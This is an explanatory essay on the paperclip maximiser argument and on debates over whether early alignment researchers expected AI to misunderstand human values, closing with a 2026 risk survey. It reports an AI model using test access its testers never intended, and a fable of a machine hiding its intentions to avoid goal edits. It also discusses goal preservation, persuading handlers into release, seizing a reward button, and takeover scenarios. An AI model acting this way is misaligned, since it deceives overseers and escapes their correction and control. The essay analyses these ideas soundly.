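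The editors also added a historical note. At first it stated as fact that the example's original lesson was a failure of inner alignment, in which people give the AI some other goal but its internal processes settle on one that seems arbitrary. An editor later changed this to "Yudkowsky has since stated" that this was the lesson, which is more accurate because the March 2003 message doesn't contain it. The term "inner alignment" comes from the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Yudkowsky could have had the idea long before then, but nothing in the message distinguishes a badly chosen goal from a badly learned one. His 2018 description doesn't quite do so either, because a utility function could look random to us in both cases.

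The message does say that a machine can be highly intelligent and still pursue something people consider worthless. Bostrom makes the same point in his first passage, so the two texts agree on more than one would expect from the later argument.

Yudkowsky may have encouraged the reading he now rejects. Conn (2016), in *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence*, reports a talk in which Yudkowsky said that AI run amok was less likely to resemble the Terminator than the overeager broom that Mickey Mouse brings to life. The broom fetches water, as Mickey ordered, and doesn't stop. A speaker can use different examples for different dangers, so the talk doesn't disprove his account of 2003. But people who heard it could reasonably have concluded that the danger was a machine doing too much of what it was told.

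Some LessWrong users objected to the renaming because a paperclip maximiser, as most people understand it, is a different idea from a squiggle maximiser. They have a point, because whatever Yudkowsky meant in March 2003, Bostrom published a paperclip example about a mistake in goal design a few months later, and writers who use the example that way can cite him.

### The argument, premise by premise

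Neither text from 2003 sets out a complete argument. Goertzel, an AI researcher, complained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical statement of the argument. He had to construct one himself, and two of its steps are qualified with "probably". In 2016 Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan a list of statements and asked which he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs were not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the first statement too full of jargon to judge.

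With the jargon removed, the paperclip example needs four premises:

1. A very capable system can have an arbitrary final goal.
2. Most such goals give the system reasons to gain resources and to resist changes to its goal.
3. The system is able to get its way.
4. Nothing in its goal protects people.

The first is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attacks in her Quanta Magazine column. She writes that in people, intelligence is deeply interconnected with goals, values, a sense of self and a social setting. She argues that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of an intelligence that has no goals of its own until someone inserts them. She thinks a generally intelligent machine would have to develop its goals through its upbringing, as people do.

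Mitchell's objection is a good one against the idea of a finished mind waiting for instructions. It is weaker against the premise itself, because the premise is only that the combination is possible, and humans are a narrow sample of possible minds. If goals develop during training and designers can't simply insert them, designers also have less control over the result, which is close to what Yudkowsky fears. The objection matters more for the fourth premise, since a machine with a human upbringing might end up with fairly human goals.

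Another objection, which Yudkowsky came close to in 1998, is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is right and do it. LessWrong grants in a footnote that something like this is conceivable. But a machine could discover what people call right without caring about it, so the objection also depends on moral knowledge motivating every possible mind.

The second premise has two parts, one of which is about resources. In the list he gave Caplan, Yudkowsky said that a paperclip maximiser doesn't hate people, but it could make paperclips from their atoms, so leaving them alive has an "opportunity cost". His *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (September 2024) answers the objection that the solar system is enormous, so a superintelligence could leave one planet alone. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky,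 so a machine that collected all the Sun's light would lose less than a billionth of it by letting our share through. Yudkowsky compared this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but won't hand over unless he wants to.

Yudkowsky's opponents can also use the figure. If sparing the Earth would take so few resources, a machine that cared about people even slightly might do it. Yudkowsky accepts that it would take few. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. He concludes that almost everything depends on whether the machine cares. The second premise therefore can't support the argument without the fourth.

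A machine might also stop after making a thousand paperclips. Yudkowsky answers that companies will keep building more persistent systems, because systems that stop easily can't solve hard problems. His example is a security test in which OpenAI's o1-preview model had to break into another program and retrieve hidden text. The program failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command to print the text.

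That is good evidence of persistence, and of a model using access its testers had not meant to give it. It is weak evidence that a system will gather resources without limit, since the model needed the access for its task. Companies also have reasons to want systems that stop. In Russell's example, a robot so persistent that it cooks the family cat ruins its maker's sales. Yudkowsky also argues, more theoretically, that a lazy AI might build a tireless one to do its work. This is possible, but it assumes that the lazy AI's goals don't limit what its successor does.

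Bostrom supported the claim that the machine would resist changes to its goal by comparing it to a friend. Someone who truly cares about you wants to go on caring about you, and would refuse a pill that turned him into your enemy. Likewise, a machine that judges every option by its effect on paperclips would reject a new goal, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Retellings usually leave out his condition that the machine must have "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal", which he noted people may not have. Today's chatbots have no line of code stating a top goal, so it is unclear how far the reasoning applies to them. Bostrom also meant it partly as good news, because a machine that started out friendly would want to stay friendly.

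On the third premise, Bostrom wrote that the first superintelligence would "quite possibly" be unrivalled. He thought that even a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer might persuade its handlers to release it, and he cited "preliminary experimental evidence". This was Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, a role-play in which Yudkowsky played the AI, so it is weak evidence for a claim about real machines.

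The usual objections are that an AI has no body and that other AIs would keep it in check. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects both, although he is a critic of the paperclip argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he pointed out that a powerful AI could take control of existing robots or help design new ones, and that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. He also argued that rival AIs may all fail together because companies train them in similar ways. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz added that human balances of power depend partly on people being able to be in only one place at a time, whereas software can copy itself.

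These replies make a takeover easier to imagine but don't show how likely it is, which depends a lot on how fast AI improves. Bostrom thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take "days rather than years", which would leave no time to learn from smaller failures. If it takes a decade, people will probably see some failures first and can respond to them. LessWrong describes a slow version in which society automates itself so thoroughly that a fairly ordinary system can take over the rest with some narrow trick. This version needs no sudden leap, but people would have to keep handing over control after things had started to go wrong.

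Most of the remaining disagreement is about the fourth premise. Yudkowsky says the argument rests only on the idea that nothing the machine wants involves happy, sentient beings who care about one another. He thinks an uncontrolled process would practically never produce a goal involving such beings, just as a monkey at a keyboard would practically never type Shakespeare. Critics reply that developers train today's models on enormous amounts of human writing. According to Amodei, models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from this writing, and later training selects among them instead of building a goal from scratch.

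Yudkowsky answers this too, arguing that monkeys typing according to the statistics of English three-letter sequences would be far more likely than ordinary monkeys to produce Shakespeare, but their chances would still be effectively zero. The analogy assumes the point in dispute, which is whether human writing conveys about as little of human values to a model as three-letter sequences convey of *Hamlet* to a monkey.

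### How many goals the machine has

One of the most common arguments about the example is over whether the machine must have a single goal, and a small calculation helps here. Suppose a machine controls 100 units of matter and each object it makes uses one unit. It scores 1 point for each paperclip, 2 for each staple, and 1,000 for the first clock, but nothing for further clocks.

| Plan | Score with three goals | Score when human welfare also counts |
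|---|---|---|
| 100 paperclips | 100 | 100 |
| 1 clock, 99 staples | 1,198 | 1,198 |
| 1 clock, 89 staples, 10 units for people | 1,178 | 1,678 |
| 1 clock, 79 staples, 20 units for people | 1,158 | 1,658 |

With three goals, the machine's best plan is to make one clock and 99 staples, which scores 1,000 + (99 × 2) = 1,198 points and still leaves nothing for people.

Suppose the machine also has a fourth goal, worth 50 points for each of the first 10 units that go to human welfare. Each of those units would otherwise have become a staple worth 2 points, so the machine gives people 10 units and scores 1,000 + 500 + (89 × 2) = 1,678. It doesn't give them an eleventh, because that would score nothing. The outcome for people changed because the new goal concerns them, and adding a hundred more kinds of stationery would not have changed it.

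The weight given to that goal also matters. If human welfare scored only 1 point a unit, the AI would always choose staples. How the goal is defined matters too. LessWrong gives the example of an AI that measures happiness by counting smiles, and so rearranges human faces or covers the galaxy in "tiny smiling faces", a phrase Yudkowsky used in 2008.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that pessimists make the hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it "in a clean, consequentialist manner". A consequentialist chooses whatever leads to the best result by its own standard. He said Anthropic's researchers had found real models to be far more psychologically complex.

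MIRI called this a common misconception and quoted a reply by Yudkowsky: "The number of things It wants bears zero relevance to anything." Yudkowsky explained that he and others had talked about one goal because that makes the reasoning easier to follow, and that a machine with two goals or a hundred would give the same result. Mowshowitz reproduced the exchange and called Amodei's description a clear strawman. He also quoted Harlan Stewart, another critic of the essay, who objected that Amodei doesn't say which critics he is answering. Without names, it is hard to check whether anyone holds the view Amodei describes.

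The calculation shows that Yudkowsky is right about the number of goals. But a forum commenter who defended Amodei was also right that "monomaniacally focused" fairly describes how such a machine would behave, even if it describes its list of goals poorly. The machine in the example has three goals and spends 99 of its 100 units on staples. If a machine has a hundred simple goals and most of them stop needing resources, nearly everything ends up going to whichever goal stops last. The commenter thought Amodei's real mistake was to call this a hidden assumption when its proponents had argued for it openly.

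The other half of Amodei's sentence is harder to answer. The calculation assumes a machine that compares every plan and picks the one with the highest total, and Amodei doubts that AI models work like that. In his account, training can teach a model how to carry out a task as well as what to achieve, so the model doesn't have to work out for itself that gaining power would help. Yudkowsky's point about staples doesn't answer this objection, because a machine with three goals instead of one is still a maximiser.

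Mowshowitz responds that he expects a sufficiently advanced AI to outgrow its psychological complexity and act more or less optimally, as he thinks people do when they become very good at something. He adds that power is useful to almost anyone, including someone who lives by rules or tries to be virtuous. That is reasonable, though a person's rules may forbid seizing power. His claim about advanced AI is a prediction about systems that did not exist when he wrote, and a thought experiment about paperclips can't confirm it.

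Amodei rejects the claim that catastrophe is inevitable, but it would be another error to say he concluded that AI is safe. He finds a more moderate argument plausible, which is that AI models develop strange behaviour for many reasons and some of it will be both persistent and destructive. For instance, he imagines a model that concludes it is playing a video game in which the aim is to defeat all the other players. None of his examples depends on a machine that adds up scores, so the danger he describes would remain even if the paperclip model turned out to be a bad description of AI.

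### Factories, forecasts and stupid machines

Yudkowsky has complained of a misreading in which the first powerful AI appears in a paperclip factory instead of a research laboratory. Because machines mechanically carry out orders, in this version, the AI does what its owners intended but far too much of it. An essay on the Lifeboat Foundation's website starts similarly, with "an industrial program" whose goal is to maximise paperclips and which also has general intelligence and an internet connection.

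Neither text from 2003 begins in a factory, but in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an AI manages a factory and is given the goal of maximising paperclip production. People who took the factory from that book read it correctly. But it is a mistake to think the factory matters, because keeping superintelligence away from production lines would not remove the danger.

The 2017 browser game *Universal Paperclips* has probably introduced more people to the factory version than any philosopher has. The player is an AI that starts by making paperclips one click at a time and selling them, and ends by consuming the universe. LessWrong lists a link to the game from October of that year. The game is a good introduction to the idea that more resources help with almost any goal. But the player spends the early part setting prices and buying wire, and could easily come away thinking that the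 example is about a business that got out of hand.

According to LessWrong, paperclips were chosen partly because they are an unlikely goal for anyone to program, and partly because they carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning a war. An AI that vaporised everyone to eliminate cancer would illustrate the same point, but the merits of the goal might distract readers. Some people take the example as a forecast and object that nobody would build such a machine. Bostrom says that a design mistake "could" produce a paperclip maximiser. Mitchell, retelling his example, writes that humanity "will die out". She is describing what follows from his premises, but readers who miss that will take it for a prediction.

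Journalists can explain the example correctly in a few lines. The Economist's account, which Innovation Toronto reposted as *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, credits Bostrom, quotes his sentence about transforming the Earth, and explains that the silly scenario has a serious purpose. Still, an example that needs so much explaining has drawbacks. One LessWrong user worried that people would rightly dismiss the literal scenario and then dismiss the whole risk too. Another regretted that the field had always used paperclips, because several different examples would have let readers work out what they had in common.

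The psychologist Steven Pinker raised a third objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), arguing that such scenarios need an AI brilliant enough to rearrange matter but dim enough to wreck the world through an elementary misunderstanding. He considers working out what a speaker means to be part of intelligence. Mitchell similarly complains that alignment researchers consider machines' "inability to discern what we really want them to do" an existential risk, and that most discussions imagine a superintelligence without humanlike common sense.

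Bostrom's paperclip maximiser makes paperclips because that is its goal, not because it misunderstands its instructions. It might understand that its programmers wanted something else. In the same 2003 paper, he suggested that people could ask a superintelligence to help determine "the real intention of our request", which implies that he expected it to understand requests. Yudkowsky had already answered the charge of stupidity in his earlier message, saying that the goal looks stupid only from a human point of view. There is a separate dispute about what other early researchers expected AI to understand.

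Pinker's objection works against some popular versions, including the enchanted broom, which doesn't understand what Mickey wants. He also argued that people clever enough to build such a machine would hardly give it control of the world without testing it first. This point is stronger because it doesn't depend on what the machine understands. Amodei partly answers it when he writes that AI models are known to behave differently in different circumstances, so a problem could arise in training and not show up in tests. Testing may therefore miss some dangerous systems, though not necessarily most of them.

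### A parable about capitalism

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is a superintelligence, and on the first page of the argument he says that corporations are not superintelligences, because they are too loosely integrated to count as a single intellect and do many things worse than one person can. He points out that you can't have a real-time conversation with the scientific community, and the same is true of a company. Readers who see the maximiser as a portrait of the modern company, which pursues profit and treats everything else as raw material, are mistaken about what he meant.

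It works better as a comparison. Wiener's bottle factory, which maximises output until its owner goes bankrupt, is a story about both a business and a badly chosen goal. A company can also neglect whatever its accounts leave out, as the machine in the calculation neglects people. The comparison is weaker on the third premise. Companies depend on employees, customers and courts, all of whom can refuse to cooperate, while the paperclip maximiser is frightening because it doesn't need anyone's cooperation.

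Another passage in the same paper fits worries about corporate power better. Before he returns to the paperclips, Bostrom warns that the developers of a superintelligence might make it serve only a small group, "such as its own creators or those who commissioned it". In that scenario, the machine does exactly what its owners want, with no mistake about the goal.

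## Whether early researchers said AI would not understand human values

According to a popular account, researchers at MIRI predicted that AI would misunderstand what people want, and were proved wrong when language models turned out to understand it well. MIRI's defenders answer that its researchers never doubted that AI would understand people, and that the hard part was always getting it to care. In the LessWrong post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) described both positions and fully agreed with neither.

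The dated texts partly support each side. Years before OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in 2023, MIRI's researchers wrote that a superintelligence would understand human wishes. They also wrote that it would be very hard to state those wishes in a form a machine could use. They did not expect AI to become so good at language so early.

### Three claims about a burning building

The story critics usually cite comes from Yudkowsky's November 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In it, your elderly mother is inside a burning building, and you use a wheelchair and can't go in after her. You have an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that keeps resetting time until the outcome you specified happens. It can't take instructions in English, so you show it a photograph of your mother and tell it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main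 then explodes and hurls her body into the sky.

Some invented distances show what went wrong.

| Outcome | Her distance from the centre | The pump's order | Your order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firefighter walks her out unhurt | 40 m | Joint 2nd | 1st |
| She gets out with terrible burns | 40 m | Joint 2nd | 2nd |
| An explosion throws her body clear | 90 m | 1st | 3rd |

The pump prefers the explosion, and it treats the other two outcomes as equal because burns don't affect distance.

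People who argue about whether a machine "understands your values" may mean any of three things. *Prediction* means that the machine can tell what you would approve of. If you ask it about blowing up the gas main to get your mother out of a building, it answers that you would be horrified. *Ranking* means that people have a usable function that takes any outcome and returns roughly the score you would give it. MIRI called the task of supplying such a function "value specification" or "value identification". *Motivation* means that the machine acts on your ranking, so it gets your mother out alive even when an explosion would be quicker.

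One of these claims could be true of a machine without the others being true. A swindler can predict people's wishes very well without being moved by them, and printing a perfect ranking in a book doesn't make anyone follow it. Barnett separates prediction from ranking by pointing out that a machine that understands people might lie or stay silent, which would prevent them from using its knowledge to score anything.

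### What the texts say, from 2007 to 2017

Yudkowsky's 2007 story about a wish-granting pump mostly concerns how to rank outcomes. The pump has no mind, so its failure can't show that minds are bad at understanding people. Yudkowsky was arguing that every condition you add to a wish leaves another gap. If you wish for your mother to get out of a burning building and forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. A complete wish would have to cover her health, her state of mind, the family dog, and whether her life is worth more than every copy of a Bach fugue. "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality," he wrote. He also touched on motivation, concluding that a genie is safe only if it shares your values.

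In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay, complaining that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He is right that the essay doesn't say so. He also wrote that the example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". The pump isn't an AI, but it was reasonable to read the essay as a parable about AI, because it compares patching the wish to programming an expert system one fact at a time and discusses what genies would do at higher levels of intelligence.

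*Value is complex and fragile*, a later retelling from 2012, comes much closer to the popular version. It introduces the burning building example with the claim that a mind which didn't evolve with us "won't share our common sense" and "wouldn't know what not to do". Anyone who learned the argument there could easily conclude that the danger was an AI's ignorance of human values.

In September 2013, Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, wrote the essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* in reply to Richard Loosemore. Loosemore had argued that a machine too confused to tell human pleasure from a compulsory dopamine drip would be too confused to be dangerous. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would know the difference. He expected it to understand your meaning better than you do, but still pursue whatever goals its programmers had actually given it.

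At least some readers understood this distinction. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a LessWrong discussion of Loosemore's views, a participant wrote that Yudkowsky expected the machine to "understand perfectly well" that its programmers didn't want the drip. An answer about loading values into AI, in Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015), gave the philosophical reason. It cited Hume's law, the principle that no one can derive what they ought to do from facts alone, and concluded that cognitive power doesn't by itself prevent a bad outcome.

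Bensinger's essay also makes a less remembered point about timing. Programmers have to set the goals of an early, weaker machine, which he called the seed. The seed may not yet be clever enough to follow an instruction such as "start understanding the true meaning of my sentences", and by the time its successor is clever enough, it has goals of its own and no reason to give them up. Bensinger was therefore confident that a superintelligence would understand what people mean, but doubted that a machine would do so while people could still set its goals. GPT-4 is evidence against that doubt, because it understands ordinary requests and its developers can still retrain it.

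In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) agreed with Bensinger about motivation. He argued that a machine could work out what its designers intended without being moved to do it, just as people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't give up contraceptives. But he gave more space to ranking. In the section "Valuable Goals Cannot Be Directly Specified", he concluded that if human values are as complex and fragile as Yudkowsky thought, writing them out by hand is "difficult if not impossible".

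He did not think the problem was hopeless. Writing a rule for recognising cats in a video is just as hard, yet a system can learn to recognise them from labelled examples, and he hoped a machine could learn values in a similar way. But he warned that a machine shown examples of happy people might learn to value anything human-shaped that acts happy, and build animatronic puppets. A machine that asked about gaps in its examples might still spend one week asking about wind patterns and another about elevation before asking whether the people needed brains.

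That machine lacks common sense, and few people who have used a modern chatbot would expect it to start with the wind. But a little later in the paper, Soares wrote that a system with a good enough model of people may already know that they care more about brains than about the wind. The difficulty would then be getting the system to use that knowledge "in exactly the right way". A reader can therefore find support in the paper both for the claim that AI wouldn't understand human values and for the claim that it would understand them but not act on them.

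By October of that year, at least one sympathetic reader was using the popular wording. Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, defended another MIRI paper, by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, against Loosemore's criticism. He read the paper charitably, as a message to laymen that "getting the AI to understand human values right is hard". He may have used "understand" loosely, to include having the right values, but a newcomer could not have known that.

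In *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk at Stanford on 5 May 2016, Yudkowsky (2016) asked whether someone who could formally specify the preferences of an arbitrarily powerful agent could get it to move one strawberry onto a plate safely. He assumed for the sake of argument that the agent would follow whatever preferences it was given, and asked whether anyone knew what preferences to write.

MIRI's abridged transcript, *AI Alignment*, gives the example of a robot that has to fill a cauldron. The robot scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Its owner would also subtract 10 points if the workshop floods, add 0.2 if the result is funny, and subtract 1,000 or more if someone dies. If the robot fills the cauldron but floods the workshop, and the result is funny, the outcome scores 1 for the robot and 1 − 10 + 0.2 = −8.8 for the owner. The robot also keeps pouring after the cauldron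 looks full, because the probability that it is full never quite reaches 1 and more water always raises it slightly.

Later in the talk, Yudkowsky told a fable about a machine built to produce smiles. As it gets smarter, it realises that its programmers would not want it to tamper with people's brains, and it hides its intentions so that they won't edit its goals. The programmers may be delighted, he said, because the machine seems to be getting "lots of new moral problems right". This is the clearest early example of a machine that predicts what people value without being motivated by it. It also shows that Yudkowsky was warning, nearly seven years before GPT-4, that good answers to moral questions might be falsely reassuring. However, the fable is also about a bad ranking of outcomes, because the programmers were wrong to score outcomes by smiles.

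Soares (2017) returned to the cauldron example in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google. In passages that Barnett quotes, he called Mickey Mouse's runaway broom "pretty realistic" for a fictional AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He then named two critical jobs: designing a good process for learning values, which concerns ranking, and making sure that the part of the machine that chooses actions is "correctly hooked up" to the result, which concerns motivation.

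### Barnett's argument

In an October 2023 post, Barnett disputed the claim that MIRI had only ever considered motivation hard. He did not accuse MIRI of predicting that AI would fail to understand human values, and he called that accusation a strawman.

Barnett had plenty to quote, including Yudkowsky's 2016 talk and Soares's value-learning paper and 2017 talk. MIRI's machine-learning agenda, Taylor et al. (2016), also lists "specifying the right kind of objective functions" as one of two major obstacles to alignment. People were still talking this way in 2023, when Rational Animations released *The hidden complexity of wishes*, an animated version of the burning-building essay, eight days before Barnett's post. According to a summary, the film shows why specifying our values to a powerful optimiser is far harder than it seems.

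Barnett's most striking quotation is from Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of MIRI's ideas. The page describes a hypothetical function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value". It says that such a function "probably solves the whole problem". If "the whole problem" means alignment, this is very strong evidence for Barnett's view. But the sentence follows a remark about "the central problem of value identification", so the phrase may refer only to that problem.

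Barnett then turned to GPT-4. When asked whether to blow up a building to get someone out, GPT-4 advises against it and explains why in plain language. He thought it could rank outcomes almost as well as an ordinary person, and that people would soon be able to use a model's verdict on almost any outcome as a score. He did not say that GPT-4 cared about the outcomes. He concluded that one of the two hard problems MIRI had described now looked easier, so MIRI should be more hopeful.

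In a later comment, he asked what other role the complexity of human values could have played in MIRI's argument. If complexity makes it harder to get a machine to care about the right thing, then a function that captures that complexity should make it easier, because the machine would only need the short instruction to care about whatever the function returns.

### The replies

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would give a thumbs-up. He said that complexity matters because people must get something complex into the machine's preferences, which is much less straightforward than getting it into its predictions. He compared progress on prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might well use them, but they are no reason to expect one soon. He explained the ambiguous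 wording of old essays by saying that nobody had foreseen GPT-4, so nobody had phrased every explanation to prevent misreadings after it.

Soares said that choosing what to aim a machine at made up less than 20% of the problem, and that most of the rest was being able to aim it at anything at all. He also doubted that GPT-4 had dealt with the smaller part. He argued that knowing to call for help when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre falls far short of naming something that would still be good after a superintelligence had pursued it as far as it could. He thought the best approach was probably indirect, with the machine working out what people would want instead of following a list. When Barnett asked for a testable prediction, Soares said he did not expect upcoming models to invent such an approach if they were trained only on text from before 1991.

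To support his memory of his own views, Soares quoted the abstract of his value-learning paper, which says that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. That sentence comes from the later, published version. The January 2015 abstract, as given in MIRI's *New report* (2015), said instead that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor", which is a point about ranking. Soares's recollection is still sound, because the January introduction already includes the comparison with contraceptives. But the change in the abstract suggests that his emphasis moved towards motivation.

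Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations in detail. He said that MIRI had reluctantly adopted the term "value specification" in 2014 for the part of alignment that would remain once somebody could make a machine reliably maximise diamonds. Diamonds are easy to define, so this would show how to motivate a machine to pursue a goal, but not how to rank outcomes. He said that MIRI considered the remaining part "smallish but nontrivial", and he suspected that its use of the term had been needlessly confusing. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, is consistent with this account. According to its contents page, the section on value specification begins on page 9 and the next section begins on page 11, whereas the section on reliable agents runs from page 3 to page 8.

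Bensinger also conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match humans in science generally. He called this an update to some of their models of AI. Barnett suspects that the expectation that language ability would come later explains much of the old pessimism about ranking. If machines learn to understand language only just before they become superintelligent, people have no time to use that understanding for alignment.

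Barnett also cites a line from 2010 that says controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Another commenter wrote the line, and Yudkowsky quoted it and replied "Well said". The commenter was arguing that machines would get from one ability to the other quickly, and wasn't discussing alignment. Yudkowsky's reply is fair evidence that he expected language ability to arrive late, but it doesn't show that he thought the danger came from misunderstanding.

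Barnett complained that Yudkowsky was answering a generic opponent who had made similar arguments to him before, and that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had all misread the post. His complaint had some merit, because Yudkowsky's reply warned against concluding that he had once thought superintelligences would struggle to understand humans, and Barnett had explicitly disclaimed that conclusion. Soares apologised for making Barnett repeat himself, and Bensinger thanked him for a clarification. About a year later, Barnett wrote that he had been too careless with his language and that people had misread the post in a predictable way.

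Some of the discussion went beyond who had said what and considered whether being able to ask GPT-4 about values helps solve alignment. One participant said that a few lines of code could ask GPT-4 what is good, but a few lines could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. Another replied that a stranger on the phone doesn't know the situation and thinks too slowly, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision and share everything it knows.

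A third participant argued that as a machine's model of the world improves, every goal becomes easier to describe in terms of that model, including goals nobody wants the machine to have. If so, human values would have to become easier to point to relative to other goals, not just easier than they were before.

In 2024 Yudkowsky added that you can't attach a function to a machine directly. It must take some physical form, such as a person who presses a button when things go well, and a machine that wants the button pressed may drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett replied that people could probably keep control of the checking, partly because judging an answer tends to be easier than producing one. By then they were disagreeing about how well people can supervise a capable machine, and rereading the old essays can't settle that.

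### Two meanings of "human values"

A commenter on the argument thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most of the other commenters meant what people say when asked what they value or would do. MIRI meant what people would want after ideal reflection, with more knowledge and more time to think, an idea Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. You can get the first from GPT-4 or a random passer-by. Working out the second would take new moral thinking, which the commenter considered about as hard as making new scientific discoveries.

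The two meanings mostly give the same answer for the burning building, because nobody needs ideal reflection to reject the explosion. They may differ on other questions in Yudkowsky's essay, such as whether a frozen head is a person or how much a chimpanzee is worth. The confusion also appears outside LessWrong. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, call "human values" a flexible expression that writers often leave at an intuitive level.

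This explains part of the dispute. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that solving the problem would take more than a machine can infer from examples people have labelled, which makes sense only if ordinary answers aren't enough. But Barnett notes that the 2007 essay refers to "all the judgments you would make" and treats them as already contained in your brain. He also points to Yudkowsky's advice to begin with a limited machine that does one task, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. That would require only an ordinary grasp of what people find acceptable, but Yudkowsky still expected it to be hard to convey.

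### What the texts settle

Bensinger in 2013, Soares in 2015 and Yudkowsky in 2016 all described machines that know what people want but do something else. The popular claim that early researchers said AI would not understand human values is therefore wrong. The mistake is understandable for anyone who learned the argument from a summary in which the danger came from AI lacking common sense.

The texts also don't support the claim that motivation was the only hard part of alignment. Soares thought that writing out values by hand might be impossible, and Taylor et al. listed the objective function as one of two major obstacles. A problem that makes up less than 20% of alignment could still be very hard, and MIRI's researchers wrote about this one as though it were.

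It is less clear whether GPT-4 solved the problem early researchers had in mind. They were most confident that people could not write a ranking of outcomes by hand, and GPT-4 doesn't contradict that, because it learned its judgements from data. Soares favoured learning from data in 2015, and it has gone better than his example of a machine that asks about the wind would suggest. But he also wanted a ranking that would hold up when a superintelligence searched for the highest-scoring outcome it could find, including outcomes involving puppets. GPT-4's sensible answers to everyday questions don't test whether its judgements would hold up under such a search.

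Recollections don't fill the gap. Soares recalled several occasions on which Yudkowsky had distinguished what people value from what they give a thumbs-up, but he had not looked them up, and Yudkowsky wished that someone had archived his old conversations. A reviewer of Barnett's post had a different recollection, that people in 2007 believed nobody could safely get even a rough version of human values into a usable form, because only a superintelligence could do it and it would kill everyone first. This is also one person's recollection, but it agrees with what Bensinger wrote about the seed in 2013.

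### The argument since 2025

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares focus on an AI's motives. They argue that current training methods will leave an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high scores during training. As Soares did in 2015, they compare this with natural selection, which shaped people without making them care about its "goal". No programmer writes a utility function in this version, so Barnett's evidence about ranking has little bearing on their argument. One critic objects, much as Amodei does, that training on human writing at least makes human-like concepts available to shape an AI's motives, while natural selection had nothing comparable.

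*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* questions whether safety requires a full ranking. It argues that the motives that matter most are those that make an AI reject opportunities to go rogue, and that these need not be especially human. A rescue robot that refuses to blow up buildings or deceive its owner might be safe without any view on Bach. This conflicts with Yudkowsky's claim that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality. He would presumably reply with the example of the mother who falls from the window after you forbid explosions. The essay partly allows for this, since it requires the AI to behave safely in every dangerous situation it actually meets.

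## Whether alignment researchers think catastrophe is near-certain

Most alignment researchers who have answered surveys don't think catastrophe from AI is near-certain. A minority thinks it would be if someone built superintelligence with roughly today's methods. Yudkowsky and Soares are the best-known members of that minority, and people can easily mistake the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for the view of the whole field.

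### The 2026 survey

The best current figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026, before the event, the organisers asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people let them publish their answers. The median was 25%, and some very high answers raised the mean to 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. Nine people answered 70% or above.

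Even if all nine count as near-certain, the other fifty outnumbered them by more than five to one. But nobody answered below 5%, so it would be just as wrong to report that the respondents consider the danger negligible. The two famous extremes that Field cites, Yampolskiy's 99% and LeCun's effectively zero, are both outside the range of answers.

A median of 25% contradicts the claim of near-certainty, but an accurate report of the survey could still alarm the public a good deal. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% estimate inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

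The median answer, a one-in-four chance, covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so it would be wrong to report it as the chance that AI kills everyone. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose control. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One would not count a future in which people's considered preferences still had a major influence, even if no humans like us were around. Another asked how much control most of us have over our own time today.

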